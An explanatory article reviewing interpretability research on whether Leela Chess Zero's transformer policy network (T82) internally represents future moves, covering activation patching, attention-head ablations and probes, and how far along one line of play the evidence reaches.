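# Does Leela Chess Zero's policy network look ahead along one line of play or several?

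## What is Leela's policy network, and what would it mean for it to look ahead along one line or several?

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built by volunteers and modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a tree search uses those estimates to explore continuations move by move. With both parts, Leela competes with Stockfish, the usual champion among chess engines, to be the strongest player in the world. The network can also choose a move in a single pass, without the search, and it still plays well. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to find out how. Their experiments suggest that in some tactical positions the network internally represents moves that lie two or more turns ahead. It is less clear whether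 the network does this only for the move it chooses or also for moves it rejects, and whether it compares different continuations.

### The search around the network

Leela's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible positions from the one on the board (the root). Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule by which the tree grows. For every position s in the tree and every legal move a, the program stores a prior P(s,a), which comes from the network; a count N(s,a) of how often the search has tried the move; and the average value Q(s,a) of what it found below that move. From each position it follows the move with the highest value of

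Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b and the factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network on it once and passes the estimated result back up the path, flipping the sign at each step because a gain for one player is a loss for the other. When its budget of positions or time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits at the root.

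Leela's
 full engine looks ahead because programmers built search into it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues therefore removed the search and studied which algorithms the network had learned in training. They focused on the policy network, which maps a board to a probability for every legal move. A second output, the value head, uses the same internal computation to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

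The question is interesting because the policy network plays well on its own. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested a recent Leela network by always playing its policy's top move. It reached a rating of 2374 Elo and solved 93.5% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles. T82, the somewhat older network used in most of the look-ahead studies, solves 88.6% of the same set, according to Sandmann and colleagues.

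### Inside T82

T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Leela's earlier networks were convolutional, so in each step a square exchanged information only with its neighbours. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needed at least seven steps to reach a1, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains. In a transformer, any square can use information from any other in one step.

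T82 treats the 64 squares as a language model treats the tokens (words or parts of words) of a text. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, its activations, which 15 layers update in turn. In each layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much the receiving square takes from the sending one. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network. Information can move in both directions between any two squares, whereas in most language models it moves only from earlier words to later ones. A small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Jenner and colleagues put the size of T82 at 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues at about 95 million, but the difference does not affect the experiments.

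Because every square keeps its own activations, researchers can examine what the network stores on a particular square, such as f7 or g4. Many of the attention heads are also easy to interpret. The Leela developers found that most of them follow the movement of one kind of piece, although nobody programmed them to. For example, a head might link squares a knight's move apart.

The original T82 receives the current position and the seven before it. This is awkward for experiments that alter the board, since an altered position has no history, so Jenner and colleagues trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without those earlier positions. One study uses a different network, BT4, which also has 15 layers but has 32 heads in each and about 191 million parameters. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists a version of BT4 as the network the project sends to engine competitions,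 and T82 as a smaller alternative.

The last component, the policy head, is easiest to follow with an example. In this invented position, White is to move and has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on c5, a rook on f8 and pawns on b6, g7 and h7.

One candidate move puts the white queen on g8, next to the black king. The knight guards g8, so the king cannot take the queen and the rook has to. The rook now fills the last free square beside its king, and from g8 it no longer covers f7. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate.

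White's other candidate move is to take the black queen on c5. The b6 pawn recaptures, and White must then retreat the knight to g4 because the g7 pawn attacks it. This leaves White with a knight against a rook, a somewhat worse game.

Research on Leela counts each player's turn as one move, which chess players would call a ply or half-move. In the first line, the queen's sacrifice is the 1st move, the rook's capture is the 2nd and the knight's jump is the 3rd. A move's target square is the square the piece lands on, so the target squares in this line are g8, g8 and f7. For the queen trade, they are c5, c5 and g4.

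To score these moves, the policy head turns each square's final activations into two vectors, u for the square as a starting point and v for the square as a landing point. The score (logit) of a move from square s to square t is the dot product of the two:

z(s→t) = u_s · v_t

The policy head discards the scores of illegal moves and converts the rest into probabilities with the softmax function, p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). The score of the queen sacrifice therefore depends only on the final activations of c4 and g8, and not on those of f7, where the mate happens. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would nonetheless keep information about a future move on that move's own squares, as it does for the present move. If so, some attention head must move the information on f7 to c4 or g8 before the last layer, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often seems to do this. The form of the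 policy head may also favour separate computations for separate moves, a pattern that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report for BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

### What training asks of the policy

Leela's policy learns to reproduce the outcome of a search, as AlphaZero's did. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every search during training and chose each move with probability proportional to its visits at the root. Leela's training searches instead stop once further visits barely change how the visits divide among the root moves. For each position in the training games, training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves' shares of the visits.

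Suppose a search of the example position makes 800 visits: 720 to the queen sacrifice, 40 to the queen trade and 40 to other moves. The training target π is then 90% for the sacrifice and 5% for the trade. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss −Σ_a π(a) ln p(a), which is smallest when the network's probabilities p match π.

These visit shares reflect a comparison between lines. A search starts from the network's first guess and concentrates its visits on the root moves with the highest values, so *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes it as a way of improving the policy. The sacrifice gets 720 visits because the search followed it to mate, followed the trade to a worse endgame, and kept returning to the better line. T82 learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model rather than its own, but Jenner and colleagues consider the objective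 much the same.

The loss, however, depends only on the final probabilities, not on how the network computes them. One network might trace the queen to g8, the rook to g8 and the knight to f7. Another might have learned that a sacrifice usually works with a queen on that diagonal, a knight on h6 and a king hemmed in by its own pawns. Both would earn the same loss on this position. The network also has only 15 layers in which to imitate a search that evaluates hundreds of different positions. Training therefore makes look-ahead useful but not necessary, and we can only tell which kind of solution the network found by examining its internals.

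### Measuring what happens inside

Most of the experiments change something inside the network and record how the probability p of one particular move changes. They express this as a change in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below. In one of Jenner and colleagues' experiments, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average. For a move that starts at 50%, a fall of that size takes the log odds from 0 to −1.88. The odds are then e^(−1.88), or about 0.153 to 1, so the probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same fall takes a move from 95% to about 74%, or from 5% to about 0.8%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes the measure more loosely as a decrease in log-probability. Changes in log odds and log-probability are nearly equal for improbable moves, but differ more as the move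 becomes more probable.

In terms of the scores, the log odds of a move a are

z_a − ln Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b)

A move's probability falls if its own score drops or if a rival's score rises. Since the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one move's score also raises the probability of every other move. Both effects matter in any experiment that involves two or more candidate moves.

The main tool is activation patching, which uses two boards, the original and a "corrupted" version with one small difference. In the example, the corrupted board could omit the pawn on h7. The king can then escape to h7 after the knight reaches f7, so the sacrifice loses a queen for nothing. The experimenter runs the network on both boards and stores the activations. They then run it on the original board again, but at one chosen point, such as square f7 after layer 10, they replace its activations with those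 from the corrupted board and let the computation continue. If the probability of the sacrifice drops sharply, f7 at layer 10 held information that differed between the two boards and that the network's choice depended on. If the probability doesn't change, either the information was not there or the network did not depend on that copy of it.

What such a test can reveal depends on how the position is corrupted. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate corruptions for each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that pushed the previously best move below 10% in Leela's policy but barely affected a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. A change that also affects the weak network probably spoils the move for some obvious reason, so one that affects only Leela is more likely to involve whatever deeper computation Leela performs.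 Cruz points out that the test can miss effects spread over many components, because it replaces only one at a time.

Ablation is a cruder method. The experimenter sets an internal quantity to zero, such as the single attention weight through which g8 receives information from f7, and again measures the log odds. This can test one precise route between two squares. But that quantity may never be zero in normal operation, so the output could get worse simply because the change disrupted the network. A convincing ablation therefore includes a control, such as showing that zeroing other weights in the same head does less harm.

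A probe is a small classifier trained on thousands of positions to read a fact, such as where the 3rd move will land, from the network's activations on each square, without changing the network's computation. If it is accurate on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. To check that the probe isn't working out the answer by itself, experimenters compare it with the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. Even a very accurate probe cannot show that the network uses the information. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's replies from T82's activations, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that those replies affected the choice of move.

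### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The network considers several moves" can mean at least four things.

In the weakest sense, looking ahead along several lines means that the network scores many immediate moves. In the example, it might give the sacrifice 60% and the queen trade 30%, and divide the rest among the other moves. Every policy does this, including one that only reacts to surface features of the board, so a spread of probabilities over several moves is no evidence of look-ahead.

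Single-line look-ahead is the stronger claim that the network represents the continuation of one move and uses it to choose the present move. Here it would mean that when the network chooses the sacrifice, its activations encode the knight's later arrival on f7, and that disrupting this information lowers the sacrifice's probability. The network need not represent what follows the queen trade. It could assign the trade a low probability because a queen trade is rarely better than a forcing check.

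To look ahead along several lines, the network must also represent the second continuation. In the same pass, its activations would encode both the knight's jump to f7 after the sacrifice and its retreat to g4 after the queen trade. Activity related to g4 would not be enough to show this, because the knight can also move there immediately and the network may be representing that legal move instead.

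The fourth claim is that the network compares the two lines and plays the sacrifice because that line ends in mate and the other in a worse endgame. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for this kind of comparison, which they say they did not test. A network can represent two lines without comparing them. For example, it might encode the retreat to g4 and still reject the trade for an unrelated reason.

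The softmax makes this last distinction less sharp than it looks. Suppose the network works out each line separately, and each line's outcome sets the score of its first move. The final probabilities would then depend on which line ends better, even though no component represents both outcomes together. That seems enough to count as a comparison, though a minimal one. The evidence would have to show that the outcomes affect the scores. A suitable experiment would alter what the network represents about the end of the queen trade, leave its representation of the sacrifice intact, and check whether the choice shifts towards whichever line now ends better.

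All of these claims need a reference line. Studies of Leela take their positions from puzzles on the chess site Lichess, and each puzzle comes with a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. The principal variation is an obvious reference line that can mislead, because it does not depend on what Leela would play. In the example, it is the sacrifice, the capture and the mate. Suppose the network gives the queen trade 55% and the sacrifice 30%. Its favoured line, the one that starts with the move it ranks first, is then the trade followed by the retreat to g4, and the principal variation is a rejected line.

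Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only puzzles that Leela solves, about 22,500 in all. In each of these, the network gives at least 50% to every move the player has to find, so the favoured line and the principal variation start with the same move. They note that when the network fails a puzzle, it may well be following a wrong continuation, but there are many of these and no annotation identifies the one it followed. Such failures are not rare. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the solution ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. If a probe finds the knight's jump to f7 in such a puzzle, it has found part of a line the network did not choose, and the experimenter still has to look for the continuation of the move it did choose.

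## What shows that the network represents the line it favours?

The main evidence that T82 represents future moves comes from Jenner and colleagues, who studied only the line the network prefers. They ran three kinds of experiment on the same puzzles: they measured how much the choice of move depends on each square of the board, cut connections between squares, and trained probes to decode a move that the network had not yet played.

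### The puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. The player has exactly one winning move at every turn, and each puzzle the researchers considered is at least three moves long.

In one of them, used as the running example, Black's king is on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file and lets a white rook move from d4 to h4 and give mate. The target squares are therefore g6, g6 and h4. Without the 3rd move, the 1st would simply give away a knight.

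A network can solve many Lichess puzzles with simple rules of thumb, and such puzzles would reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues filtered them out using Little Demon 2, a weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find, so both the 1st and 3rd moves had to be hard to find. The opponent's reply had to be easy, so they kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave that reply at least 50%. Otherwise the 3rd move might depend on which reply the opponent chose, and there would be no single correct move to look for inside T82.

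These filters, together with the requirement that T82 solve the puzzle, left about 22,500 positions, or 2.5% of the original set. The results therefore apply to forcing tactics that are too hard for a small network, and the researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. A later section discusses how the filters also affect whether the experiments could have revealed a second line. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and did not adjust them after seeing the results. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, nothing in the procedure selects for puzzles in which a look-ahead mechanism is active.

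### The altered boards

The altered boards for activation patching had to spoil the winning move for T82 while barely affecting the weak network. Jenner and colleagues allowed the move's log odds in the weak network to fall by at most 0.2, which would take a move from 50% to about 45%. Alterations that exceeded this limit were often obvious, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacked the square where the piece would land.

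They also discarded boards that were much better for the player than the original, because these usually just offered a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the example, the altered board has a pawn on h6. The rook can still go to h4, but the pawn now stands between it and the king, so there is no mate and the knight sacrifice fails.

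### The square where the 3rd move lands

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded how far the log odds of the knight move fell. In an early layer of the example, patching h6 has the largest effect, as it must, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In a late layer, patching g6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the policy head scores the knight move partly from that square.

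In the middle layers, much of the information the network's choice depends on passes through h4, the square where the rook will land. The network could in principle have sent the information about the h6 pawn straight to g6. The role of h4 is harder to explain without look-ahead, because the square itself looks the same on both boards. Any difference in its activations between the two must have come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is information about whether a rook on h4 would give mate.

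The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. Patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 (margin of error 0.04), which is the fall from 50% to 13% worked out earlier. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves and the altered square. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

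This comparison is demanding because the puzzle's annotation fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance, while the comparison square is whichever of the 61 mattered most in that position. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner used this comparison to argue that the target squares seem to matter because the 3rd move lands there, and probably not just because they are generally important squares on the board.

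The selection of altered boards somewhat favours this result. A good way to ruin a sacrifice without much effect on a weak network's output is to spoil the move that follows the sacrifice, so information about that follow-up will often differ between the two boards. But the selection criteria don't involve the 3rd move's target square, and they don't determine where in the network the difference will appear.

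Patching the square where the opponent's reply (the 2nd move) lands has no comparable effect when no other move in the line lands there. Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they selected puzzles in which even the weak network finds it. Or the measurement may be unable to detect it, because if the network lost track of Black's best reply, White's 1st move would look no worse and its probability would have no reason to fall. Patching the squares from which pieces start also has little effect, and the researchers could not establish why. Cruz sorted the puzzles into finer groups and found the same on both points. The causal evidence for a "line" is therefore mostly about the player's own moves, with little about the opponent's reply between them.

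### From the 3rd move back to the 1st

Jenner and colleagues looked for the attention head that brings the information on h4 to g6 by patching the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. Vasil Georgiev, a co-author, was the first to notice this head and to suggest that it moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", although it all happens within a single pass.

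The head's attention weights fit this description. In the example, the relevant weight sets how much information the head moves from h4 to g6. Across the dataset, the corresponding weight is the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if the largest weight fell at random.

A large weight may not affect the output, so the researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Keeping this weight and zeroing the other 4,095 in the head had a much smaller effect. Removing 4,095 weights is by far the larger disturbance, so general damage to the network can't explain the first result.

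In most puzzles, zeroing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the only route. Jenner and colleagues say that other heads may carry information in the same direction. The timing is still consistent with information moving from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, since the former matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the latter dominates after layer 12.

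An example from Sandmann and colleagues also suggests that the solution emerges late in the network. They applied the policy head to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would have played at that point. Their puzzle is another mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice, this time on g3. The early layers favour captures, a check leads by layer 9, and a quiet rook move leads at layer 12, but all of these moves lose. The knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output.

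### What the piece could do from there

L12H12 concerns the connection from the 3rd move back to the 1st. Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network computes what the 3rd move would achieve. They used what they call piece-movement heads, whose attention follows the moves of one kind of piece. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, they identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

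Suppose the network uses rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking the information that leaves h4 through those heads should then make the network less likely to choose the knight sacrifice, because it could no longer connect the rook's arrival with the king on h8. The researchers ran this test on each puzzle, blocking the heads for whichever type of piece makes the 3rd move. They left intact the connection from that move's target square to its starting square (h4 to d4 in the example), so that the network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that the network would still have consequences to work out. The example puzzle ends in mate on the 3rd move, so it only illustrates the method.

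In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5, compared with 10% for L12H12. But the two interventions differ greatly in size. For a rook move, the cut removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in all, while the L12H12 intervention removes one.

The controls are more informative. Jenner and colleagues made the same kind of cut in the heads for the other two types of piece, and separately cut the flow of information out of a random square. Neither did much harm. For a rook move, the first control covers the 49 knight and bishop heads, so it removes more weights than the main test does. The choice of move therefore depends specifically on information that leaves the 3rd move's target square along the paths open to the piece that will land there.

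That is what we would expect if the network were working out the consequences of the 3rd move. The researchers acknowledge that the same heads probably do simpler jobs too. A rook head connects h4 to the rest of its rank and file whether or not a rook is about to go there, and the experiment doesn't separate this use from look-ahead.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

So far the evidence shows that certain squares and connections matter, but not that the network's activations identify the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head computes its weights partly by comparing the activations of two squares, and the probe does the same with numbers of its own. Its formula is

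Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (h_y^L)ᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁}^L + c )

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and y is any of the 64 squares. The left side is the probability that the 3rd move lands on y, given where the 1st move lands. On the right, h_y^L is the list of 768 activations on square y after layer L, and h_{t₁}^L is the corresponding list for square t₁. The probe learns the matrices U and V, each with 32 rows and 768 columns, which reduce the two lists to 32 numbers each. The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose, which makes the whole product the dot product of the two shorter lists. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. As written, the learned constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the softmax.

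In the example, t₁ is g6. The probe compares the activations on g6 with those on each square, and it succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. Giving the probe g6 as an input is fair because one can read the first move from the network's own output.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. A probe trained the same way on a copy of the network with random weights reaches only 15%. A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so some of the probe's accuracy comes from the position of the pieces, which presumably survives even in a random network. But most of the 92% must come from what T82 learned.

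A second formula of the same form takes the 3rd move's target square and finds the square the piece comes from:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( (h_y^L)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_{t₃}^L + c′ )

Here s₃ is the starting square, and U′, V′ and c′ are learned separately. In the example, this probe should start from h4 and pick out d4. During training it receives the true target square, but in use it relies on the first probe's prediction. The 92% refers to the target square alone.

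Sandmann and colleagues repeated the probing on 23,601 solved puzzles, selected with the same filters, and got 90%. They used the original T82, which receives the earlier positions of the game, whereas Jenner and colleagues had used their retrained version. The retraining is therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

The activations encode the 3rd move, and the network's choice depends on the 3rd move's target square. It is reasonable to infer that the network uses the encoding the probe found, but the team didn't demonstrate this directly. A direct test would remove exactly the information the probe reads and check whether the network abandons the knight sacrifice. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but that other, arbitrary changes to the activations do about as much damage. The team also had no result in which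 adding information from the probe led the network to choose a particular different move.

### The same tests on the value head

The patching and ablation results above all concern the probability of a move. Jenner and colleagues repeated those experiments with the value head, measuring effects on the log odds of winning, ln(p_win/(1 − p_win)), instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were broadly the same. L12H12 was as important as before, with an effect of 0.49 on the log odds of winning. The one new finding was that L14H3, a head in the last layer, matters a great deal to the value head.

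The two heads share almost all of the network's computation, so the researchers expected similar results, and the agreement is not independent confirmation. The probability of winning does help with one ambiguity. A move's log odds can also fall because a rival move has become more attractive, but the probability of winning does not depend on competition between moves. When it falls too, the intervention has probably damaged the network's assessment that the position is winning, which in these puzzles depends on the tactic.

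### Mostly sacrifices

In the example, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, because White offers a knight and Black takes it. The first two moves also share a square in 83% of the puzzles in the filtered dataset, compared with 47% before filtering. Sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network, which would explain why many remain after the filter removes the puzzles it can solve.

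The patching effects are generally much stronger in puzzles where the reply lands on the same square as the first move than in those where it lands elsewhere. Cruz, who used the same dataset and retrained network, measured an average patching effect of 0.73 for L12H12 in three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, no attention head has a strong effect.

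In most of the experiments, Jenner and colleagues found the same pattern in both groups, though weaker in one, but the head L12H12 is an exception. When the first two target squares differ, zeroing the single weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st has less effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The control that made the original result convincing therefore fails in this group, and the head may have a different function there. The published averages are best read as evidence about sacrifices, and as weaker evidence about other tactics.

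The overlap also means that, if Black captures on g6, the information reaching that square might concern the capture and not White's knight move. In puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares, cutting the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's had an even smaller effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's. The 1st move therefore seems to be the one that matters, although this test could only use puzzles in which L12H12 matters little to begin with.

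### Why call this look-ahead?

Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network, but had to settle for something broader. They define look-ahead as representing moves the network is likely to make later and using that representation to decide which move to make now. The probe supports the claim that the network represents later moves, and the patching and ablation experiments support the claim that it uses this representation to choose its current move.

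Neither the probe nor the interventions would be enough evidence alone. Jenner said that with only the probe, it would be very unclear what the result meant, since a network can contain information without using it. The interventions show that something affects the output, but it takes an argument to connect it with future moves. Jenner argues that the effects are large, that they occur at the squares and connections where look-ahead would produce them, and that the team could find no other good explanation. A critic can reply that a learned pattern would depend on the same squares.

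The definition also doesn't specify the algorithm. In the interview, Jenner described two possibilities. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and pick a 1st move that prepares it, which needs only one line. Or it might work out good follow-ups to several possible 1st moves and use them to evaluate those moves, which needs several lines. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, because every measurement follows the continuation of the move that the network ends up choosing.

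Even along that line, the effects are uneven. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they appear, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10% or less, but that some puzzles show essentially no effect, even after all the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and could usually explain why, though Jenner conceded that readers might not find this convincing and called it one of the main reasons for scepticism. Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place, because a mechanism is probably hard for a network to switch off completely, but that in many positions simpler heuristics already settle the move, so disrupting the look-ahead wouldn't change it. This is plausible, but the experiments can't distinguish such a position from one in which the network doesn't look ahead at all.

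## How far along a line does the evidence reach, and in which positions?

The 2024 experiments stopped at the 3rd move, the player's first follow-up. Cruz applied the same methods to the 5th and 7th moves and sorted the puzzles by type of tactic. The evidence is weaker for later moves, varies greatly between tactics, and is much thinner for the opponent's moves than for the player's.

### Longer puzzles

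For the 5th move, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, some of which continue that far. For the 7th, Cruz selected about 2,200 puzzles from the full Lichess database of about 4 million, each with a principal variation of exactly seven moves. In these, the player's 7th move lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves use, so that patching that square could distinguish the 7th move from earlier ones.

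Long, hard puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The weak network may now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer has to predict the opponent's reply. T82 must still give each of the first three moves at least 50%, but this doesn't apply to the 5th or 7th move. Some puzzles may therefore end in a move that T82 wouldn't play even when given the position immediately before it. If a probe applied at the start of the line fails to find such a move, that is only weak evidence about how far ahead the network looks.

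Without the condition on replies, some of these puzzles may also lack a single correct follow-up. Both changes make late moves harder to detect, so the seven-move results may understate how far ahead the network looks.

### Labelling puzzles by where the pieces land

T82 handles sacrifices differently from other tactics, and a long line can contain several of each. Cruz therefore labels every puzzle by its sequence of target squares. The first target square gets the number 1, each new square gets the next unused number, and a repeated square keeps its number.

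The three moves in the knight sacrifice from the previous section land on g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. The prefix is M if the line ends in checkmate and N if it does not, so the knight sacrifice is an M112 puzzle. The labels leave out the squares that pieces start from, because patching those had little effect.

Longer labels work the same way. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures the player's piece on one square, then another on a second square, and the player makes the 5th move of the line to a third. To compare stages of a line, Cruz uses the letters A, B and C for any three different squares. The 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves of an 11223 puzzle form the pattern AAC, and so do the 3rd, 4th and 5th.

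### The 5th move and the 7th

Cruz trained probes on puzzles labelled 1123456, in which the first two moves go to the same square and each later move goes to a square of its own. The probes are less accurate for more distant moves. For the 7th move, accuracy is low, only slightly better than that of a probe on a network with random weights. All the probes learn from the same puzzles, so the small dataset can't by itself explain the decline.

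The probes' accuracy also rises from layer to layer, then drops sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads rely mainly on information about the immediate move, so there is little need for information about later moves to stay readable through the last layer.

Activation patching gives similar results. In most of the five-move groups, patching the 5th move's target square noticeably lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move. In most of the seven-move groups, patching the 7th move's square has a small but measurable effect that varies considerably in size. Cruz concludes that the 7th move, the player's fourth turn, is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence for look-ahead to the 5th move is reasonably good, but the evidence for the 7th consists of two weak signals, though the looser filters may partly explain their weakness.

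All these measurements follow the principal variation, so they don't show whether the network represents any other continuation. If each side had just two sensible options at every turn, there would be 2⁷ = 128 different seven-move lines, and these experiments examine one of them. A later section covers Cruz's separate experiment on puzzles with two candidate moves.

### Which tactics show the effect

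How much a future move matters depends on how its square relates to those of the two moves before it. Cruz found the same ordering for the 3rd move in three-move puzzles and for the 5th move in five-move puzzles:

| Pattern | What happens | 3rd move | 5th move | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
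| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The ordering makes sense in chess terms. In an AAC sequence, the player gives up a piece, which only the follow-up can justify. In an ACC sequence, the player ends by capturing on the square where the opponent has just landed. Such a capture is often a natural move, so the network may be able to evaluate the line without working it out in advance, though Cruz did not test this explanation.

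The pattern is less regular for the 7th move, and for the 3rd move in longer lines. For the 7th move, ACC still has the weakest effect, but AAC and ABC have about the same effect, and even this holds only among puzzles that begin the same way. The 3rd move's effect is about equal in the groups 12223, 12334 and 11223, where the hypothesis predicts weak, moderate and strong effects, respectively. All three groups end in an AAC pattern, so the 5th move may be overshadowing the 3rd.

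Cruz analysed every group with at least 50 puzzles, which guards against selecting only favourable groups. But the hypothesis came from the same results that now support it. Predicting the effects in groups nobody has examined yet would be a stricter test.

If the ordering holds, it suggests that T82 applies similar processing wherever a given pattern occurs along the line, rather than having learned unrelated mechanisms for the 3rd and 5th moves. Cruz describes this as general pattern-matching that does not depend on timing, and says the experiments cannot show whether it amounts to planning.

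### Which attention heads carry the information

The head L12H12, which often carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, also carries information there from the squares of later moves. Cruz zeroed individual attention weights in this head and found that it carries information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's in 11223 puzzles, and does so less strongly in 11234 puzzles. In three of the seven-move groups, including 1123456, the head has a small role in carrying information from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's.

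When the AAC pattern occurs twice, the later one tends to take precedence. Among five-move puzzles that begin with 112, the usual connection from the 3rd move to the 1st is weakest in the 11223 group, where the connection from the 5th move is strong.

In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also moves information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's. This resembles a chain in which information passes from each future move to the one before it, but all the transfers within a layer happen at once. The information L12H12 moves to the 3rd move's square can therefore reach the 1st move's square only through layers 13 and 14.

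Cruz reports several groups of puzzles in which the attention head L12H12 does not behave as expected. In 12334 puzzles, the last three moves form an AAC pattern, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move, but it carries information from the 3rd move to the 1st. Patching the 5th move's square still has a larger effect in this group than in 12345 or 12344, so the 5th move's information presumably takes another route. In 12344 puzzles, the expected connection from the 3rd move to the 1st is missing, and Cruz says the head seems to be doing something else entirely. The connection is also missing in seven-move puzzles that begin with 123.

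L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Zeroing its connection from the 3rd move to the 1st does more damage in M112 puzzles than in N112 puzzles. L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in lines without a mate. It has little effect in three-move puzzles. In the five-move groups where it matters, it carries information almost only from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's, so it adds a second route for the 3rd move but doesn't extend the look-ahead further.

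L12H17 matters most when the opponent captures the first piece and the player's 5th move returns to that square. In those puzzles the network relies on it more than on L12H12. Cruz describes the puzzles where L12H17 matters as five-move puzzles that begin with such a capture and whose 4th and 5th moves land on different squares. This description is only approximate, because the head also matters a lot in groups 11222 and 12223, which don't fit it.

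L13H3, in the next layer, plays a smaller part. It seems to carry information from the 3rd move to the 1st in five-move puzzles that begin with a capture and where the 4th move shares a square with the 3rd or the 5th. Two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13, matter when the first three moves land on the same square. But cutting their connections between the squares of the line has little effect, so their role is unclear.

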